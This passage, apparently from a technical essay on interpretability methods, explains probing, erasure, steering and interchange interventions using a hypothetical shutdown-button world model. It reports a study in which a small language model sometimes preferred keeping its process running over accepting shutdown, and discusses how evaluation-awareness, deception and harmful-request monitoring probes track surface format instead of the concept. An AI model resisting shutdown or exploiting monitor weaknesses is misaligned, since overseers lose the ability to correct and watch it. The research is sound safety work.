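A probe on the raw input shows whether the signal was readable before the network processed it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a classifier based on word frequencies in the responses. Both were scored by area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The word-based classifier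 came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another. Probes sometimes do clearly better, as in *Structured but Silent* (2026), where probes for the capabilities a query requires were 79% accurate on queries with misleading surface cues, against about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text.

A network that encodes the operator well can pass all of these checks except the shuffle within groups. The remaining check is to test the same probe, without retraining it, on inputs changed so that the press and its correlates occur separately. The separated test set provides these inputs.

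### Weak and strong decodability in a robot controller

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) base their definitions on that last check in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They call a variable weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from new data similar to the probe's training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays correct after a change to the inputs that determine the variable. The variable is steerable if moving the latent along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the variable had changed.

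They studied π0.5, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. A probe on the first language-model layer predicted task progress, measured as the fraction of the run remaining. Its $R^2$ was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then changed the target in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images of the robot handling the pear. The probe's output hardly changed, so it had apparently been predicting progress from the images alone.

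They retrained a probe at layer 10 on pairs of original and altered instructions, labelling every altered case "no progress". This probe responded correctly to the change, but its $R^2$ on ordinary runs was only 0.33. Sensitivity to the instruction was near zero in the first five layers and appeared around the sixth. Choosing a layer by accuracy on ordinary runs would therefore have led them to one that lacked the relevant information. Someone fitting a press probe would make the same mistake by choosing an early layer where the operator's outline is easy to read.

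The ordinary controls had not revealed a problem. Probes fitted to shuffled labels did far worse than the real ones. On one task, a probe on π0.5's activations reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 on unfamiliar runs, while a probe on the raw observations scored about −2,600. So extreme a score probably reflects the raw-input probe's poor extrapolation more than whether progress is visible in the images.

Steering at the first layer did not change the progress readings at later layers or make the robot's actions resemble those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable. However, they steered along the first-layer direction, not the layer-10 direction that had passed the instruction test, so no single probe went through all three tests.

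### Safety probes that followed the prompt

The same problem has turned up in probes meant for monitoring language models. Several groups have fitted probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chats, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format separately from whether the prompt was a test or real use, much as the separated test set varies press, operator and alarm. The usual kind of probe labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as evaluations and none of the chats. It also labelled 94.5% of users' chat requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them as benchmark questions.

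A probe trained on all four combinations made that mistake only 7.2% of the time. Balancing the format helped, but it may not have isolated the concept, because every "real use" prompt came from a single collection of chats and every "evaluation" prompt came from elsewhere. The new probe could have learned to recognize the collection. Similarly, engineers who balance the operator and the alarm could still get a probe that detects the lights or the log entry.

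Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks identical and varied only the wording around them. Six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of presenting ordinary use gave 36 pairings. Difference-of-means directions from two halves of the tasks under one pairing had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different pairings had a cosine of 0.37. A direction can therefore be nearly identical across samples of tasks and still depend on how the researcher worded the contrast. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between probe score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pairing. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

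Probes for malicious requests have failed in a similar way. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one set of probes scored 99% to 100% on four collections of harmful prompts but only 18% to 37% on cleaned versions that controlled for phrasing. The probes had mostly learned trigger words and the form of an instruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that deception probes with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 also respond partly to text that is merely about deception.

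In some training data, the concept and its correlate always have the same labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes fitted where the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give. A probe for "true" is then the same as a probe for "the prescribed answer". In deceptive contexts the two sets of labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.37 for truth there scores 0.63 for the prescribed answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids this overlap by including questions where the instructions conflict with the facts.

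Complete overlap also undermines attempts to subtract the correlate afterwards. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning, and a probe told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy. When they removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. But removing the benchmark also removed the label, so a network that represented reasoning type perfectly would have given the same result. The drop therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe was detecting format alone. They acknowledge that the procedure may have removed genuine signal, and they left repeating the test without the benchmark variable for later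 work.

### From the latent to the prediction

If engineers designed around all of these failures and found a direction that passed every check, they would understand much of how information about the press gets from the input into the latent. They would still not know what the later layers do with that information, because none of the checks examines those layers.

The robot study suggests that a probe can detect information the model doesn't act on. The layer-10 probe responded when the target in the instruction changed, so that information was present. Yet when the researchers changed the named fruit and let the robot act, it reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured a similar gap in the directions it selected. Pushing the activations along one of them typically had an estimated effect of a few percent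 of what the probe's coefficient implied.

Suppose N2 also carried an unused trace of the press, like the one Li and colleagues describe. A probe on that trace could pass every check. During a remote press, the probe would correctly detect the press, while N2 would predict from "$O$ and $A$" that the agent would keep running.

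## Erasing the probe's direction or pushing along it

Engineers have to change the latent and see whether the prediction changes to find out if the later layers use what a probe has found. The two simplest changes need only the probe's direction. Erasure removes the latent's component along that direction, so the probe can no longer distinguish a press from no press. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which pushes the latent toward "pressed" or away from it.

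### Removing a direction

Let $h$ be the latent and $w$ the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Erasure replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the latent $h$ extends along $w$. Subtracting that much of $w$ from $h$ gives a new latent $h'$ with $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, and the rest of the network then runs on $h'$. If the halt predictions get worse, something along $w$ was contributing to them.

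Erasing a direction can lower a network's accuracy even if the network doesn't use a representation of the press. Suppose N1's later layers predict a halt when the press coordinate exceeds 0.5, and N2's do so when the operator and alarm coordinates both exceed 0.5. Engineers erase the class-means direction from each network. In the most common kind of press, with the operator present and the alarm sounding, N1's press coordinate falls from 1 to −0.12. N1 stops predicting a halt in every press among the 1,000 cases, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. N2's class-means direction has components only along the operator and alarm coordinates. Erasing it also removes every halt prediction, and N2's accuracy drops from 92.5% to 50%.

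In N1, the erasure also lowers the operator coordinate in that common case from 1 to 0.07, so the model would no longer predict that the operator appears in the next frame.

Projecting out one direction often leaves the variable readable along another. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier can beat guessing the most common label. When the variable is correlated with others, this stopping rule can make INLP remove those too. A least-squares probe on N1 finds the press direction exactly, and the first round removes it. But a new probe can still predict the press with 92.5% accuracy from the operator and the alarm, so the next round starts removing those.

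### What amnesic probing found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property from the final layer's activations and measured how much BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

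They used two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, which lowered accuracy only to 89.7% for broad parts of speech. The second gave the true labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. They reasoned that accuracy should recover if the model had lost only the labels. N2 would pass this second control in the case of a button press. If engineers erased N2's direction, supplied the true value of $B$ and retrained, N2 would reach 100%, better than before, even though it never had a press variable.

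The random control was weakest where INLP removed the most dimensions. For grammatical dependencies, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and almost any network would fail after that. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three properties, and for two of them random removal did more harm than INLP. They also tried mean projection, a single-step replacement proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which removes only one class-means direction per class. For detailed parts of speech, mean projection lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%. The original conclusion about parts of speech therefore still holds when fewer directions are removed.

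*LEACE* (2023) gives the theory behind this. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average latent, and it derives the smallest edit, on average, that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no variable such as the press, the edit simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{\beta \cdot (h - \mu)}{\beta \cdot d}\, d$$

where $d$ is the difference of class means, $\beta$ is the weight vector of a least-squares probe and $\mu$ is the average latent. The regression probe sets how far to move, and the latent moves along the class-means direction. In N1, the press coordinate becomes 0.5 in every case. The operator and alarm coordinates shift by about 0.41 but stay on the correct side of 0.5, so N1 loses the press and keeps the other two. Fitted on balanced cases, the edit would not move them at all.

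### When erasure changes nothing

An engineer who gets a null result has to rule out several other explanations before accepting the obvious one, that the network contains a press latent but doesn't use it.

The network may have used the information before the layer where it is erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries. When they masked the word BERT had to predict and erased phrase-boundary information from its middle layers, accuracy did fall somewhat.

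The information may also survive in a form that linear erasure misses. Ravfogel and colleagues used word vectors on which a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. INLP reduced linear classification accuracy to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

After a variable is erased at one layer, later layers can recover it from somewhere else. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A world model that keeps earlier frames in memory could likewise recover a button press from those frames. *LEACE* addresses this problem by erasing the variable at every layer in turn, fitting each edit after making the previous ones. Doing this for parts of speech raised the prediction loss of one LLaMA language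 model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depended on parts of speech. To erase a button press from a world model that stores frames, engineers would have to apply the erasure to every stored frame as well as every layer.

Finally, other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that such repair happens but found it incomplete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (components that move information between words) help the model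 choose "Mary". Disabling all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Someone who tested only the first three would therefore have thought them nearly irrelevant. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and changed the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most by measured amounts. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those were already opposing the signal before it was changed, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. Whichever account is right, a single erasure can understate what a latent does, and testing several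 strengths measures its effect better.

Erasure can also correspond to different doses on their scale, which runs from +1 (the latent keeps its value) through 0 (it moves midway between its values for the two classes) to −1 (it takes the other class's value). On N1, the LEACE edit is a dose of 0. Projecting out the pure press direction sets the press coordinate to 0, which is N1's normal value for "not pressed". This completely reverses a case with a press (a dose of −1) and leaves a case without one unchanged (+1). If N1 had encoded a press as +1 and its absence as −1, the same projection would have put every case midway.

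### Adding a direction

Steering lets the engineer choose the dose:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward "pressed" and a negative one pushes away from it. If the prediction changes as a press would change it, that is better evidence that the model uses the representation than a drop in accuracy is, since damage alone rarely produces that specific change. A null result has the same possible explanations as before, and the push may also have been too small.

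In an empty, silent room with no press, all three of N1's coordinates are 0. We push from there along the class-means direction, which, scaled to length 1, has components of 0.65 on the press, 0.54 on the operator and 0.53 on the alarm. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the press coordinate reaches 0.52 and N1 predicts a halt. At $\alpha = 1.54$, the full distance between the two class means, the press, operator and alarm coordinates are 1, 0.83 and 0.82, and N1 predicts a halt, an operator and an alarm.

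The class-means direction steers N1 successfully even though 58% of its squared weight lies on the correlates. An engineer who checked only the halt prediction would have no reason to doubt the direction. At the smaller strength, the other predictions wouldn't show the problem either.

N2 responds to a full push in the same way. Pushing along its class-means direction raises the operator and alarm coordinates together, and N2 predicts a halt once both pass 0.5. But no push strength makes N2 predict a halt without also predicting an operator and an alarm.

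### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines scores to measure these concerns. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the variable it targets, and selectivity measures how little it changes other variables. This selectivity is unrelated to the one Hewitt and Liang defined for probes. Both scores depend on validation probes, which the researchers train separately from the probes used to make the edit.

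For an edit meant to reverse a variable, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's distribution over the variable's values after the edit, and $P^*$ puts all the probability on the new value. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For an edit meant to remove a yes-or-no variable, $P^*$ is an even split and the distance counts double, so a probe that is still 90% sure of one value gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in the probe's distribution for a variable that should have stayed the same, divided by the largest shift possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

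$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

It is low if either score is low, so an edit that does nothing earns no credit for leaving everything else intact.

We can score the full class-means push on N1 with yes-or-no validation probes that read each coordinate correctly. The push makes the press probe output "pressed" in all 500 cases without a press, so completeness is 1. In the 400 where the room was empty and silent, it also flips the outputs of the operator and alarm probes. Averaged over the 500 cases, selectivity is 0.125 and reliability is 0.22.

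Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The verb must agree in number with the subject, "boy", even though "keys" is closer to it. The subject is like the press, which alone determines the halt, and the nearby noun is like the operator. Canby and colleagues trained the probes used for editing on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were naturally correlated, and the validation probes on sentences sampled to make them independent. Engineers would do much the same if they fitted a press probe on the 1,000 cases and checked its edits with probes fitted on balanced cases.

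These are the results at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverses the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
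| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the latent across their boundaries instead of removing its component along their directions. This raised reliability from 0.46 to 0.83. Reversal was more reliable than removal at every layer. Nonlinear reversal methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits also tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

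Canby and colleagues suggest that some of the low scores for removal may arise because their validation probes had never seen erased latents, which correspond to no possible input. A sentence can have "boys" in place of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject with no number at all. Similarly, in every real case somebody either has or hasn't pressed the button, and N1 never produces a press coordinate of 0.5 by itself. Changing "not pressed" to "pressed" is therefore a better way to test whether a network uses a press latent than erasing it.

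A follow-up, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), chooses the direction without a probe. Its method takes the model's score for the desired next word minus its score for the original one, and moves the latent up the gradient of that difference. On the same verb task, the method reached a reliability of 0.87 on Llama-3-8B, against 0.77 for AlterRep, and 0.89 against 0.49 on the much smaller Pythia-70M. But on one set of sentences about a different construction, it scored 0.63 on Llama, while FGSM scored 0.96.

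Without a probe in the method, a badly fitted probe can no longer spoil the edit, but the edit also shows less about a press. The gradient of "halts" minus "keeps running" points along whatever drives the prediction, which is the press in N1 and the operator and the alarm in N2. Moving the latent along it would produce a predicted halt in both, so a changed prediction is no evidence about what the latent stands for. Khorasani and colleagues therefore scored their edits only with validation probes, not by the model's output.

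### What a steering test must predict

Zhang's experiment on IRIS is the closest published case to steering a press variable in a world model. Larger pushes along the probes' directions changed the model's predictions more. Zhang measured the change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted distributions with and without the push. For each variable tested, the correlation between push size and divergence was at least 0.96.

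Almost any direction would give a result like this. For small pushes in any direction the network responds to, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, and evenly spaced step sizes starting from zero have a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with their squares. Consistent with this, the correlation in IRIS was the same for the ball's height, where the best linear probe explained only 58% of the variance, as for the paddle's position, which a probe could read almost perfectly. Zhang compared the probes with shuffled labels, an untrained network and raw pixels, but reports no control that pushes along random directions. The experiment therefore shows that IRIS's predictions are sensitive to these directions, but not whether they are more sensitive to them than to others.

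Pushing along a random direction can work almost as well as pushing along a chosen one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers damaged one layer of a model, then tried to restore its spatial reasoning by adding activation along a chosen direction at the next layer. This recovered 8.0 percentage points. Twenty-two random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the chosen direction's effect at that strength was typical of a random one.

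A steering test of the press should therefore state beforehand which predictions will change and which will not, and should include pushes along the operator and alarm directions. Engineers should fit all of these directions on balanced cases. For N1 and N2, the expected results are:

| Starting case | Push | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No press, empty and silent room | Class-means direction from the 1,000 cases | Halt, operator and alarm | Halt, operator and alarm |
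| No press, empty and silent room | Press direction from balanced cases | Halt only | No such direction |
| No press, alarm only | Toward "operator present" | Operator, no halt | Operator and halt |
| Press, operator and alarm | Toward "operator absent" | Still a halt | No halt |
| Any | Random direction of equal length | Little change | Little change |

Only the second, third and fourth rows distinguish the networks. N2 has no press direction on balanced cases because its average latent is the same with and without a press. In a latent with 1,000 dimensions, a random push of length 1.54 would typically move N1's press coordinate by only about 0.05. If random pushes in a real network produce predicted halts nearly as often as pushes along the press direction do, those halts give no particular reason to think that the direction represents the press.

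We would also see "halt only" if the latent held the finished prediction of a halt. Cases with a disconnected button again distinguish a press variable from a halt prediction. If the camera shows the button, pushing a real press variable in such a case should make the network predict that the button will be down in the next frame, but not that a halt will occur.

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a small language model written scenarios with two possible answers, one accepting shutdown and one keeping the process running. The steering direction was the average gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores, with the accepting answer's score subtracted from the other's. The procedure pushed the model's activations against this direction at up to five strengths and kept the smallest that switched the answer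 to acceptance without taking much probability away from the two permitted answers. It changed the answer on 2 of the 84 held-out prompts where the model had preferred to keep the process running and a classifier had correctly detected the topic. It changed no answers on 192 prompts about other topics.

Davaripour's experiment has no bearing on whether a network represents a shutdown event. It built the direction from the answers and judged it by the answers, without comparing a latent with whether a shutdown had happened. A model could represent a press perfectly and choose either answer. The study does illustrate a problem for any steering test, because trying several strengths gives even a useless direction several chances to succeed. Davaripour notes that a fair baseline would need the same number of attempts. In a test of the press, each random direction should therefore be tried at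 as many strengths as the press direction.

Engineers have to search for a value of $\alpha$ because the formula doesn't fix one. Too small a push does nothing, and too large a push takes the latent outside its normal range. They can avoid choosing a strength by taking the latent's value from a run in which somebody did press the button.

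## Swapping the latent between two runs and scoring the result

An interchange intervention, or swap, takes two runs of the same network. Engineers alter one run, the base, using a value from the other, the source. To find out whether some part of the latent stands for the press, they would:

1. run the network on the source input and store that part of its latent;
2. run it on the base input up to the same layer and time step, then replace that part with the stored value;
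3. let the rest of the network run on the altered latent and record whether it predicts a halt;
4. work out what the high-level causal model outputs for the base input when $B$ takes its source value;
5. compare the two predictions.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. If a latent holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying it from the source into the base should make the network answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would mean the copy had no effect, and 15 would mean it had carried over all three numbers.

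For the rule "halt if $B = 1$", the expected answer depends only on the source, so this is a weaker test than the addition: copying the entire latent would also give the right answer. Engineers can make the test stricter by disconnecting the button in some cases, so that the high-level model predicts a halt only if someone presses a connected button. For example, the source can have someone pressing a disconnected button, and the base a connected button that nobody presses. Neither run leads to a halt. But if the swapped part of the latent represents the press, the network should now predict one, because the swap combines the source's press with the base's connected button. If that part holds the finished prediction, the network will still predict that the agent keeps running, as it will if the engineers copy the entire latent.

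A swap can also reveal that a network doesn't use a trace, even if that trace could pass every check on a probe. If N2 carried an unused trace of the press, copying it between runs would never change N2's prediction. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues compared the two methods on a BERT model that judged the logical relation between two sentences. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

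### When a simple model describes a network

Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when such comparisons always succeed. In symbols,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i(x)$ is the network's state on input $x$ after an intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level causal model, and $\tau$ translates from the network's terms into the model's. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates first and then runs the model. The equation has to hold for every input and every intervention that has a translation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat this kind of agreement as the fundamental rule of abstraction and show that several competing definitions are special cases of it.

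The translation depends on an alignment map, which matches parts of the latent to high-level variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines it as an invertible function that rearranges the latent into one block per variable, plus a leftover block for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The function must be invertible so that, after replacing a block, engineers can turn the result back into a latent that the network can continue from. In N1, the press block is the coordinate along $u_B$, and a value above 0.5 means $B = 1$.

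Sometimes no alignment exists. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that two inputs can produce the same latent even though the high-level model gives the variable different values. This happens in N2, whose latent is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, as long as the operator and the alarm don't change. No function of that latent can return 1 when the button is pressed and 0 when it isn't, so "halt if $B = 1$" is not an abstraction of N2 under any alignment.

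### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Few trained networks satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report how often it holds. For a set $P$ of base–source pairs $(b, s)$, the interchange-intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{b\leftarrow s} = \mathcal{H}_{B\leftarrow B(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the network's output on the base input after the swap, and $\mathcal{H}_{B\leftarrow B(s)}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on the base input when $B$ is set to the value it has on the source input. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

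The 1,000 cases give a million ordered pairs, and the eight combinations in the separated test set give 64. These are the scores for five swaps, each tested as a candidate for the press:

| Swapped latent | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary pairs where $B$ differs | Separated pairs | Separated pairs where $B$ differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, press direction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| N1, entire latent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
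| N1, operator direction | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| N1, class-means direction | 95.8% | 93.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% |
| N2, "$O$ and $A$" | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50% | 50% |

Swapping N1's operator direction never changes the halt prediction, because N1 uses only the press coordinate to make that prediction. The swap still scores 50% over all pairs, because $B$ is the same in the base and the source for half of them, and the high-level model's output doesn't change for those pairs either. The swap scores 0% on the pairs where $B$ differs.

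A swap that does nothing scores higher as presses become rarer, because more pairs have the same value of $B$. If a share $p$ of the cases contain a press, such a swap scores $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 90.5% when presses occur in 5% of cases. Engineers should therefore report results separately for pairs where $B$ differs. Similarly, in 2021 Geiger and colleagues took a million ordered pairs of examples and singled out those where the swap should change the answer, which they called impactful.

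That precaution doesn't help with N2. After the swap, N2 predicts a halt whenever the source contains both an operator and an alarm, which matches the source's press in 92.5% of the 1,000 cases. The score is the same where $B$ differs, and falls to 50% only when the engineers use separated pairs. The formal definition of IIA in *Causal Abstraction* includes a probability distribution over the interventions, so the score depends on the choice of pairs and is confounded if the press and its correlates occur together in them.

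Researchers often swap only between inputs that the network gets right, so that a failed swap points to a wrong hypothesis instead of an ordinary mistake. This filter can hide the problem completely. N2 gets 925 of the 1,000 cases right, and in all 925 $B$ equals "$O$ and $A$", so filtering raises its IIA from 92.5% to 100%. On the separated test set, filtering raises IIA from 50% to 100%, because it keeps the four combinations that N2 gets right and discards the four that would have revealed the problem. Engineers testing for a press variable should therefore keep the cases that the network gets wrong.

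In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They copied latents from month questions into addition problems. When the model had named the wrong month, it still produced the correct sum after 63% of swaps. In those cases, it had added correctly but made a mistake when converting the sum to a month.

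### Swapping along the class-means direction

To swap along any direction $w$ of length 1, engineers replace the base latent $h_b$ with

$$h' = h_b + (w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h_b)\,w$$

where $h_s$ is the source latent. This gives the base the source's reading along $w$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. For N1's class-means direction, $w$ has components of 0.65 on the press, 0.54 on the operator and 0.53 on the alarm.

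In the first example, the base run has no press in an empty, silent room, $(B, O, A) = (0, 0, 0)$, and the source run has a press in an occupied room with sound, $(1, 1, 1)$. Their readings along $w$ are 0 and 1.72. The swap raises the press coordinate to $0.65 \times 1.72 = 1.12$, which is above 0.5, so N1 predicts a halt and the swap succeeds.

The swap fails when the base has both correlates but no press, $(0, 1, 1)$, and the source is a remote press, $(1, 0, 0)$. The reading is 1.07 for the base and only 0.65 for the source, because losing the operator and the alarm lowers the reading by more than gaining the press raises it. The swap therefore lowers the press coordinate from 0 to −0.28 when it should raise it, and N1 predicts that the agent will keep running.

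Pairs like the first are very common in the 1,000 cases, but the second pair cannot occur because they contain no remote presses. The direction therefore scores 95.8% on ordinary pairs, higher than N2's "$O$ and $A$", but only 31.3% on separated pairs where $B$ differs.

An average also doesn't show which pairs fail. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to evaluate "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" and found a latent that scored about 78% when tested as the final answer. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded between them, the largest group consisted mostly of inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false. For those inputs, the answer equals $o_3$, so swaps can succeed even if the latent tracks only $o_3$. Engineers could similarly list the IIA for each combination of base and source. With the class-means direction, swaps succeed when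 the operator and the alarm change in the same direction as the press, and fail when both change in the opposite direction.

### Learning the direction to swap

The press direction in N1 is known because the network is invented, but engineers have to find the direction in a real network. Early researchers tested one group of neurons after another, which fails if a variable is spread across neurons that also encode something else.

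*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two neurons. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20°, and it answers "yes" if the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. For the input (1, 1), the neurons are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. For (0, 1), they are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron held only the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would change the answer to "yes". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "no". If we first rotate the neurons back by 20°, each coordinate holds exactly one input. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again then gives the correct "yes".

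Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation. It rotates the base and source latents, replaces $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. An equivalent form, which Feucht and colleagues use, is

$$h' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

where the $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. With $k = 1$, this is the formula for swapping along $w$. DAS starts from a random $R$, performs swaps on many pairs, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones the high-level model predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to reduce the difference. The network's own weights never change. Engineers compute the final IIA on pairs that they held out of training.

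*Finding Alignments* tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to just one. The hypothesis was that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. A rival model, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, scored only about 50%. That model also gives the right answer on every input, so ordinary accuracy couldn't have ruled it out.

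The paper also tested whether the variables it had found were made of simpler ones. In a BERT model trained on sentence pairs that differ by one word, DAS found a subspace that behaved like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation inside that subspace divided it into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the apparent entailment variable was a pair of word representations that the network compared later. The equality variable in the other network didn't divide like this. The same check would be useful on N2, where a two-dimensional subspace containing the operator and alarm coordinates could look like one variable for the press. A second rotation would separate it into the two correlates.

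DAS improves on the difference of class means because it penalizes swaps that go wrong, but its training pairs may not include the swaps that would correct it. In N1, for example, a direction with components of 0.94 on the press and 0.25 on each correlate is 21° from the true press direction, yet it succeeds on every ordinary pair. On the swap from a remote press into a base with both correlates, the press coordinate reaches only 0.41, so N1 doesn't predict a halt. An engineer who trained and tested DAS only on ordinary pairs could end up with this direction and an IIA of 100%.

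Engineers also have to choose the layer, the time step and $k$. Running DAS at each layer can show where a network uses a variable. In the month questions, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month almost perfectly just before one component of layer 18. Just after that component, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap a latent for the answer. If a world model showed a similar change from a latent for the press to one for the predicted halt, it would show engineers where to look for each. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, so engineers don't have to try many values of $k$.

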